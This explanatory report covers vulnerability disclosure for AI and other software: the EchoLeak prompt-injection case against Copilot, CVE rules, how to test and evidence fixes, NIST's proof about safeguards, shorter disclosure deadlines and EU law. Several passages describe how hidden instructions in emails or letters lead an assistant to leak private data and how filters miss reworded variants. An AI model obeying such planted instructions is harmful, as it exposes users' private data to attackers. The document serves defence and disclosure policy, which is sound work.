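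A customer could try the attack on its own account, with Microsoft's permission, but a failed attempt would be hard to interpret. With ordinary software, a tester first runs the attack on the old version to confirm that the test works, then runs it on the new one. That isn't possible with Copilot because the old version no longer exists. The attack might fail because the repair works, but it might also fail because the tester got a detail wrong, Copilot didn't retrieve the email that time, or a filter recognises only that particular wording.

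Microsoft should have much better evidence. Its 2022 article describes testing each cloud fix, searching for variants of the weakness and reviewing the incident afterwards. An auditor could ask Microsoft for its records of these steps for EchoLeak. The records of the search for variants would be the most interesting, because the April fix turned out to be incomplete.

A vendor could publish dates even if it wants to keep such records private. The CVE Program's rules allow an entry to identify affected products by date as well as by version. If the entry had read "affected until 20 May 2025" (an invented date), customers would have known which period to search in their logs.

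### When a hosted service gets an identifier

From 2019, the CVE rules allowed an identifier for a cloud vulnerability if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. Microsoft followed that rule, and The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues* covers the resulting criticism. Since the rules changed in May 2024, an issuer should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if other parties need to act or assess their risk. A month after the change, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would assign identifiers to all critical cloud vulnerabilities. Google Cloud adopted the same policy, according to SecurityWeek.

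The current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, keep this test as a recommendation and require a tag for vulnerabilities that exist only in hosted services. Issuers must not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that nobody will disclose, so a vulnerability that a vendor finds and fixes without disclosing it gets no entry.

Weaknesses in AI behaviour have to pass the same test as any others, but they are affected more than most by the rule that issuers should not usually count getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. A prompt that only gets past a filter would therefore rarely get a number. EchoLeak had a clearer claim to one because it could let private data leave the organisation.

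The rules also recommend separate identifiers for weaknesses that a vendor can fix independently. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main attack, but Microsoft used one identifier. That may be correct if Microsoft regarded some of them as gaps in imperfect safeguards. But as a result, nobody outside Microsoft can tell which of the three it repaired. The rules let the issuer decide whether an incomplete fix deserves a new identifier, and Microsoft's record does not mention the April attempt.

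EchoLeak fits NVIDIA's view that identifiers belong to applications, since its record names Copilot and not the GPT-4 model that Ravia says Copilot used. A CVE working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. According to CVE Board minutes, the group also thinks most problems arise in applications.

Practice among AI vendors is less settled. OpenAI issues its own CVE identifiers, but its *OpenAI CVE assignment policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes. A serious weakness found by OpenAI's own testers seems to fall outside the policy, whereas Microsoft's policy for cloud services has no such limit. Anthropic became a CVE issuer only on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

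### Is an identifier useful if nobody has to act?

The blog avleonov questions the value of an identifier when the vendor has already corrected the flaw for everyone. Each entry takes some of a security team's attention, and the catalogue is growing fast. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected about 70,000 new entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Microsoft concedes that some customers don't want to spend time on entries that require no action. It added a column to its security guide so that customers can filter out these entries, which answers most of the objection.

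Microsoft justifies the entries by saying that it and its partners learn from vulnerabilities they discuss openly. Customers may also have work to do after the repair. Security Point Break (2026) argues that for eight no-action entries Microsoft published in May 2026, Microsoft patched the problem but customers are still responsible for the exposure. A hospital whose Copilot had access to patient records would want to search its logs for signs of theft, and might have to inform patients if it found any.

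The case for an identifier seems stronger, but most of an identifier's value depends on what its entry contains. EchoLeak's entry has no dates of exposure and no signs of attack to look for. A hospital would have learned from the entry that it needed to assess its risk, but would have had to rely on Aim's article to do so.

### The effort to involve AI companies

In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the CVE Program, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the program. Johannes Clos of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Infosecurity Magazine that he would welcome them as issuers of identifiers.

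The CVE Program has also designed a six-month trial, described in *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. Participating companies must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and notify suppliers before publishing. They may not assign identifiers for products whose suppliers issue their own.

These requirements mostly concern flaws that AI companies find in other people's software, which is a sensible priority given how many bugs their models now discover. But a company could take part fully without ever publishing an entry about a weakness in its own model.

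### Four kinds of repair

A vendor can respond to an attack like EchoLeak in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Repair | Example | Evidence that it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Block emails that contain instructions for the assistant | The share of unfamiliar attacks it catches, and how many ordinary emails it blocks | Wordings the filter doesn't recognise |
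| Reduced permissions | Keep outside emails away from answers that use internal files | The access rules, and logs of refused requests | Attacks that need only the remaining permissions |
| Change to surrounding software | Stop showing outside links and images | The code change, and a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one | Other ways for data to leave |
| Retraining | Teach the model to treat retrieved text as information | Success rates for old and new weights on the same attacks, and scores on ordinary work | Attacks unlike those in the training |

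Commenting on Ravia's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that this kind of theft needs three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Reducing permissions can therefore work well, because removing any one of the three prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker. For example, *Trust No AI* recounts how Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

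Both kinds of change make the product less useful. An assistant that ignores every outside email can't summarise a message from a customer. Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text with tags and instructing the model never to obey anything inside them. This reduces usefulness less, but it depends on the model following that instruction, and models don't reliably distinguish commands from data. An access rule enforced by ordinary code gives much stronger protection.

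### Retesting with variants

Suppose the clinic-letter company adds a filter against letters with hidden instructions. It repeats the attack from the researcher's original report several times, and the attack always fails. The filter may have learned only to recognise that letter, so the company also needs to test variants with different wording, languages and file types. The entry for prompt injection in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a copy of a public catalogue of weakness types, recommends starting from known attacks and adapting them to the system under test. The testers should also hide some variants from the engineers who build the filter.

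These invented results show why:

| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 70 of 200 attempts succeeded (35%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| 10 variants the engineers had seen | 60 of 200 (30%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| 10 variants the engineers had not seen | 64 of 200 (32%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Ordinary letters wrongly blocked | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |

The third row is the best guide to what a new attacker could achieve, and a vendor that published only the first row would badly mislead its customers. But even the 15% is an average, and it could hide a variant that still works every time. If the company tried each variant 20 times, for example, a single variant could account for 20 of the 30 successes. The record should therefore list the results for each variant separately.

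Even a 1% success rate can be too high, because an attacker can send the same email to hundreds of employees. If the fix is a filter or a retrained model, the vendor should therefore also record what a successful attack could reach.

Neither Microsoft nor Aim appears to have published success rates for EchoLeak before and after the repair.

### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the final version in May 2026. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

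Vassilev treats the safeguards as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Attacks arrive as text. In the ideal version, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
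2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and outputs the first prompt that passes.
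4. This program hardly grows as n increases, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. A million takes 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. The program would then output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify these statements, even though infinitely many of them are true.

The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. The theorem alone doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. It would still hold for a safeguard that refused every prompt, which would be useless but impossible for any prompt to get past.

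A second version of the proof covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. A further weakness of this version is that the search program has to contain the checker, and a checker that is itself a large AI model can be much longer than the longest possible prompt. The program is then too long to produce the contradiction.

The proof is therefore weak evidence that any particular safeguard will fail, and Vassilev notes that it does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works. Experience is better evidence that safeguards fail. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded at a nearly perfect rate, and EchoLeak got past four safeguards in a widely used product. These results are enough to justify NIST's practical advice, which is to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the safeguards, and prepare to limit the damage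 and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth.

### What "fixed" can honestly mean

A vendor can reasonably call a weakness fixed when ordinary code blocks the route the attack used. If Copilot can no longer load images from outside addresses, no wording in an email will make it load one. The vendor can't call the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions fixed in this sense, and can only report how often a stated set of attacks succeeded on a stated date.

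The clinic-letter company might divide its entry accordingly:

> On 20 May, a code change fixed the problem with outside links in letters, and a filter reduced the problem with hidden instructions in attachments. New variants succeeded in 30 of 200 attempts, down from 64. Doctors must still check every letter. The next test is on 20 August, or sooner if the model, system prompt or filter changes.

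The company could publish all of this without helping an attacker much. It should share the texts of the successful variants and the filter's rules only with an auditor, who could then run the same tests and write new ones.

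## The 2026 change in disclosure deadlines

Aim Security kept EchoLeak private for about five months, until Microsoft had fixed it. Many finders instead set a deadline when they report a vulnerability, and publish the details when it expires, even if there is no fix. The usual deadline was 90 days. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, announced that they were cutting their deadlines to 30 days.

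### The 90-day norm

Project Zero introduced deadlines because it was concerned that vendors took too long to develop and release fixes. By July 2019, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the issues it reported in time, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

In 2021 Google Project Zero added 30 days for users to install the fix (Willis, 2021). In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a fix on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, the team normally published the details then.

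This schedule rested on two assumptions. The first was that few other people would find the same bug, so secrecy protected users while the vendor fixed it. The second was that attackers needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit (a working attack), so withholding the details gave users time to update.

### Duplicate finds and faster exploits

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online store for free. The vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports about its own products as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings and identified several bugs that seemed to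 have been patched before Anthropic reported them. Another company had found and fixed one of these, an OpenSSL bug, well before Anthropic's report.

These examples are good evidence that duplicate finds have become common, but weaker evidence about whether any particular bug will have a second finder. Google's figure is a count, so it would rise with the total number of reports even if each bug were no more likely to be found twice. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) reports a colleague's objection that AI models are slow and expensive. On this view, saying that someone else could find a bug with the same model only means that anyone can find any bug with enough time and money.

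How much a shorter embargo helps depends on how often other people find the bug. If they do so at a steady average rate of λ per day, the chance that at least one has found it after t days is

1 − e^(−λt)

Ten other people reported Anand's flaw in 42 days, so λ was about 0.24 per day, which gives an 81% chance of rediscovery within a week. A 30-day embargo would hardly have helped. For a bug that one other person finds per year on average, the chance is 22% within 90 days and 8% within 30, so the shorter deadline removes most of the risk. The formula is only a rough guide because real reports tend to arrive in waves. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a rediscovery rate that would show which kind of bug is more common.

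The evidence against the second assumption is more direct. Anand used a language model to write a working exploit from the public security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, in 30 minutes, which he says used to take experienced people days. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could turn known but not yet widely patched vulnerabilities into exploits. The model could also reverse-engineer exploits for closed-source software, so hiding source code, as NHS England chose to do, gives only partial protection.

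Anand is an expert working on code he could read, so his half hour doesn't show how long an ordinary criminal would need. Even so, Project Zero now assumes that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch appears. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) quotes the team calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

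### The new deadlines

Anthropic announced its change to disclosure deadlines on 16 November 2026. For vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. If the maintainer (the person or group that looks after the software) doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

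Project Zero had announced its own schedule three days earlier. It now publishes details 90 days after a report, whether or not there is a fix. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team no longer allows an extra month for users to install a fix, because it thinks attackers can already find the bug from the patch.

The table shows when full details would normally come out, counting from the day of the report:

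| Policy | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 29 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 59 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, high or critical, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 59 | Day 30 |

For now, Project Zero keeps a bug's details secret for longer than it used to if the vendor fixes the bug quickly. In 2028, if a vendor finishes a fix on day 29, its users will have one day to update before Project Zero publishes the details. Anthropic's schedule is better for those users only if Project Zero is wrong about how much attackers learn from the patch.

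The two also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting dates, reasoning that severity affects the harm a bug can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating if it disagrees with the maintainer. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a bug medium instead of high, and an auditor should look closely at any rating that was lowered soon after a report arrived.

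Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and will negotiate a timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. For a bug that attackers are already exploiting, it aims to publish after seven days. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from its free scanning service for open-source projects. Project Zero has dropped most of its exceptions, though it may still give hardware makers more time.

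### Whether maintainers can keep up

The main objection to the change is that finding bugs has become much easier than fixing them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025. Vendors also told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

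Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero replies that volunteer-run projects fixed every bug the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31. The team's public table, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), supports this. As of 3 November 2026, fixes to the Linux kernel had taken 7 to 31 days, and fixes to FreeType, a program that draws fonts, had taken at most four days.

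The same table's figures for commercial vendors are much less encouraging. Of the 57 closed reports from 2026, only 19 took 30 days or less, and the median was 42 days. Another 28 were still open after more than 30 days. Six had passed the 90-day deadline, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. Most of these vendors would have to become much faster by 2028.

Silvanovich's reply also doesn't address volume. The table has five closed reports for the Linux kernel and four for FreeType, whereas Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 of them, or about 12%. That suggests a long queue, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers fail to fix bugs, because some of the reports were recent and some may have been false alarms. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and agrees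 on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

Long embargoes also take work. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote that handling the large number of reports in private had led to more accidental leaks. Publishing a report immediately would let more people help with the fix. He had not made immediate publication a general rule, but he was advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

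### Deadlines for makers of AI software

Developers of AI inference servers can also receive these reports. Meta repaired Llama Stack in 11 days, which would have met a 30-day deadline. SGLang took up to 62 days to repair the two flaws that Orca reported, so it might have missed such a deadline.

Hosted services are a harder case for disclosure deadlines, which do the most good when users can protect themselves without the vendor's fix. If Aim had published EchoLeak after 30 days, attackers would have had the details about three months before Microsoft's full fix. Aim knew of no setting that would have protected customers, so a hospital's only safe choice might have been to stop using Copilot.

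Under Project Zero's new rule, the publication date will no longer depend on whether a bug counts as fixed, which ends one kind of delay. The team used to argue with vendors about this, especially for code that users never receive. An AI vendor could have had the same argument over a filter that stopped some prompt injections but missed others. The team still plans to report whether bugs are fixed.

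Thirty days may be enough to add a filter or remove a permission, but probably not to retrain and retest a large model. The clinic-letter company should therefore decide in advance which features it could switch off, and test that the assistant still works without them. Anthropic may extend a deadline for unusually complex repairs, but the clinic-letter company can't count on that.

The new rules also don't put AI developers under the same pressure. Anthropic's deadlines apply to bugs it finds in other people's software, while a separate policy covers what outsiders report to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline for other vendors open-ended by default. The July 2026 guide from CISA and its partners lets vendors and finders negotiate, but a finder with a fixed date has less reason to.

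### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. One of the two flaws appeared when PHP ran out of memory during a request and jumped straight to its cleanup code, which could treat half-built data as complete. The other left PHP using memory it had already released, so one request could corrupt the next. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's maintainers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

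The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a satisfactory fix. It had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026 and identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, another security company, found both flaws independently.

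The repair took about two months because it required major changes to PHP's core. During that time the maintainers gave the patches to distributors, which package PHP for users. OpenAI and its partners also brought in American and foreign government agencies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The plan was for everyone to release the fix together on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the foundation's account of what happened instead:

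| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread on a forum and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and brings it forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a distributor, releases fixed software more than six hours early |
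| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the official release |

PHP's advance notice gave the number of flaws, their severity and the release time, but not the affected versions or any technical details. Administrators could find their PHP servers and plan the update without learning how the attack worked. The leaked forum post was less reliable because it gave both flaws the maximum score of 10.

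The consultant who wrote that post apologised. He said a contact had told him there was no embargo, and that the contact's own source had said the same. The foundation accused Chainguard of ignoring weeks of coordination and giving attackers a fix to analyse before other users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several researchers, released the fix to everyone and told the group immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

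Secrecy may have failed even earlier. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* also describes a campaign that took control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attack attempts in the first three weeks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

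Assuming zero time from patch to attack was too pessimistic for most PHP servers, partly because an exploit built for one server rarely worked on the next. Hacktron, a security company, found that the strongest AI models could adapt an exploit to a new target in hours, while the openly available models it tested could not. The time between patch and attack is still likely to shrink.

More than 50 million servers had been exposed, and over half were still unpatched in mid-November, according to Censys data in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Many administrators couldn't easily tell whether they were safe, because version numbers were unreliable. On 19 November, PHP released fixes for 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical.

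Both sides of the argument over deadlines can use this case. Several teams found the flaws, and an attacker apparently had one of them before publication, which favours a short embargo. But the official fix came 71 days after Calif's discovery, so a strict 30-day deadline from the day of discovery would have put the details online on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix was available.

### OpenAI's five stages and Gold Eagle

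OpenAI used the PHP response to draft a plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need a head start, such as distributors and hosting companies, prepare their own updates or temporary protections.
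3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

The maintainers decide which organisations learn about a flaw before the public does. They consider how much each organisation protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep the information secret. Each participant gets only the information its work requires. The group reconsiders the timeline if details of the flaw leak, attackers exploit it, a public patch reveals too much, or the repair stalls.

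OpenAI has not decided how long the embargo should last and is asking maintainers and others for advice on that and on how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. The PHP case suggests keeping a log of who received which details, when and under what terms. Each message should repeat those terms, since two people in a row apparently believed there was no embargo.

The US government has a related clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for vulnerabilities that AI discovers. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it under Executive Order 14409, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates, helps set priorities and sends findings to vendors through VINCE, a platform that also receives reports from FLARE-AI.

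If several AI developers send their findings to Gold Eagle, it could measure how often they find the same bug. It could publish that rate without naming any product, which would help everyone setting a disclosure deadline better estimate how long a bug stays secret.

### Publishing dates and counts during an embargo

Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of sending each report (Willis, 2025). Anyone can see how old a report is and whether the vendor is late, without learning what the bug is.

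Even this can give attackers a hint about where to look. On 3 November 2026, the table listed 25 open reports about Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files.

Anthropic's dashboard mainly reports totals. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside companies had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. It had sent another 3,225 without this outside review, sometimes because maintainers asked for them.

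The new policy leaves thousands of confirmed findings without a deadline, because the deadline starts only when Anthropic reports a bug. Some are duplicates of bugs that others had reported, and sending everything at once would overwhelm maintainers. But if other people are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, the ones Anthropic hasn't reported are a risk as well. The dashboard would be more useful if it also listed how many confirmed bugs had gone unreported for 30, 90 and 180 days.

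Sometimes a vendor can publish a protection before the fix. On 23 October, PHP warned in its *News Archive* (2026) about another possible way to run code on a server and told administrators which setting to switch off. The flaw needed an unusual configuration, so the maintainers left the fix for their regular November release.

### Hash commitments

A finder can also prove later that it had written a report by a certain date, without publishing the report now. It does this with a hash commitment:

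c = H(m, r)

Here m is the report, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function. The finder first publishes only c, the resulting hash. After the embargo, the finder also publishes m and r. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it equals c, the finder has not changed the report.

The random number r prevents an attacker from guessing a report's contents. Suppose each report contained only a project, a file and a type of bug. With 680 projects, 1,000 files in each and 20 types of bug, there would be 13.6 million possible reports. Without r, an attacker could hash them all on an ordinary computer and see which one matched the commitment. If r is 256 random bits, the attacker would also have to guess r, which is not feasible. The finder needs a new r for every report and must keep it, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

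With a secure hash function, the finder also can't produce a different report that gives the same c. A commitment therefore proves that whoever published it had this exact text, or had received c from someone who did. It doesn't prove that the bug was real, that the finder was the first to discover it, or that anyone told the vendor. The date is only as trustworthy as the place where c was published. A dishonest finder could also commit to 100 guesses and later reveal only the one that was right, so readers need to see the commitments the finder never opened.

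Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 commitments on 2 November, each made with the hash function SHA-3-512. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and the commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and discovery date. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, which makes it harder to hide wrong guesses.

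The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. To prove when a commitment became public, a reader would need an independent copy of the page from that time. Anthropic could solve this by sending each new batch of hashes to an outside log, much as Meta does with WhatsApp's software. Anyone checking a revealed entry should also look for a random value, because without one, the ledger's secrecy depends on how hard the reports are to guess.

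If the researcher had published the commitment c on 4 May and later revealed a report about the missing allergies, the clinic-letter company could not plausibly say that the researcher had copied the idea from its June advisory. The researcher would still need the company's reply to prove that the company had received the report.

### Google's automatic publication

Google has gone further with reports about its own products. It will automatically publish a report to its main bug bounty programme if all of these conditions hold:

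- The researcher submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
- Google paid at least $10,000 for it.
- At least 30 days have passed since the fix, and at least seven since Google paid the reward and notified the researcher.
- It was not part of a special event or grant, which may involve unreleased products.

Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits before publication, such as removing personal data. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027. Its programmes for Chrome and ChromeOS already publish all reported vulnerabilities after a suitable delay.

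The rule could produce the kind of record that customers lacked in the EchoLeak case. An outsider could read what the researcher did and what the attack exposed, even if the fault was in a hosted service with no public code. Because Google publishes by default, a product team can't quietly leave out an embarrassing case that meets the conditions.

But Google still decides how much to pay and when a bug counts as fixed. A report that earns less than $10,000 isn't published automatically, and neither is one whose bug Google never fixes. The rule also leaves out most jailbreaks, since Google does not normally reward them. To put the published reports in context, Google could also publish the number of valid reports that earned less than $10,000 and the number of rewarded reports still waiting for a fix.

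## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: records for regulators and the public

Google chose which reports to publish. Most software companies will soon have less freedom to make such choices in Europe under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. The main requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting.

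The manufacturer is whoever sells the product under its own name, even if based outside the EU. The Act covers a company that sells its software to just one small business in the EU, whereas the US attestation rules bound only suppliers to federal agencies. Fines for violating the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*.

### Installed, hosted and open-source AI

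The Act covers AI software that customers install, such as a coding tool or a phone app, if the company supplies it commercially. That includes many free products, such as an app the company uses to sell other services.

The Act generally doesn't cover standalone hosted services, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. But the manufacturer's servers count as part of an installed product if the product could not perform one of its functions without them. The Act therefore probably covers WhatsApp's Private Processing, because Meta built it to serve the WhatsApp app. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people reach only through a web browser, even if the chatbot runs the same model.

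The Act may or may not cover the clinic-letter company's product. If doctors use the assistant in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply. If the company also sells a desktop program that depends on its servers, the Act covers both the program and the servers. It probably wouldn't cover a model that the company rents from another firm's cloud, since it excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Medical devices are also exempt because they have their own rules. The hospital should therefore ask the company to state in writing which law it thinks applies.

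The European Commission published guidance on these boundaries in July 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* warns that some cloud services could still face overlapping duties under the Act and NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services.

Open-source developers have lighter duties or none. The Act does not apply to volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project, or to open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, which the Act calls "stewards", must have a documented security policy and cooperate with regulators.

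From December 2027, a company that builds an open-source inference server such as vLLM or SGLang into a commercial product will have to tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds in that component and share any fix it writes. This could help a project like SGLang, where outsiders did most of the work of finding the flaws. It is unclear whether the rule covers code that developers copied from another project, since a copied file may not count as a component.

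### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must protect these systems against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The risk assessment must also consider attempts to change the system's behaviour, such as data poisoning. A developer can therefore prepare one set of security records for both laws. A hosted high-risk system outside the Cyber Resilience Act must still satisfy Article 15, but can't rely on compliance with that Act to do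 so.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in July 2026, changed the AI Act's dates. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The first date is nine days before the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. The Omnibus also added a provision that links the two laws' cybersecurity requirements and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. The provision can have little practical effect until Article 15 of the AI Act applies.

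### Which records reach whom

Annex VII of the Cyber Resilience Act lists the technical documentation that a manufacturer must prepare before selling a product. Part II of Annex I covers how the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities afterwards.

| Record | Public | Users | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No | Only a warning of foreseeable uses that could create significant risks | On request |
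| Design, production and monitoring documents | No | No | On request |
| SBOM | If the manufacturer chooses | If the manufacturer chooses | On request, if needed to check compliance |
| Test reports | No | No | On request |
| Disclosure policy | In practice, yes | Directions to it | On request |
| Record of known vulnerabilities and outside reports | No | No | On request |
| Details of fixed vulnerabilities | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Yes, with advice on what to do | Yes |
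| Declaration of conformity | Often, on a website | A copy or a link | On request |
| End date of security support | Yes | Yes, at the time of purchase | Yes |
| Notice of an exploited vulnerability | Only after a fix, and with the manufacturer's agreement | A separate warning | Yes, within 24 hours |

"On request" means the manufacturer keeps the document and provides it only if a regulator asks for it and gives reasons. The manufacturer must keep the technical file for at least ten years after the product goes on sale, or for the whole support period if that is longer. A regulator could therefore examine a 2028 risk assessment in 2037, but might never look at most files.

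Manufacturers of ordinary products assess their own compliance and sign the declaration themselves. The US attestation form works similarly, but the Act also specifies the file that must support the declaration. Password managers and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home face stricter rules. Their makers need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised standards or hold a suitable certificate. Those standards were still unavailable this autumn, according to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*. The stricter rules do not cover coding tools or the clinic-letter assistant.

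Even an outside assessor's report may stay private, because the assessor can generally release it only with the manufacturer's agreement.

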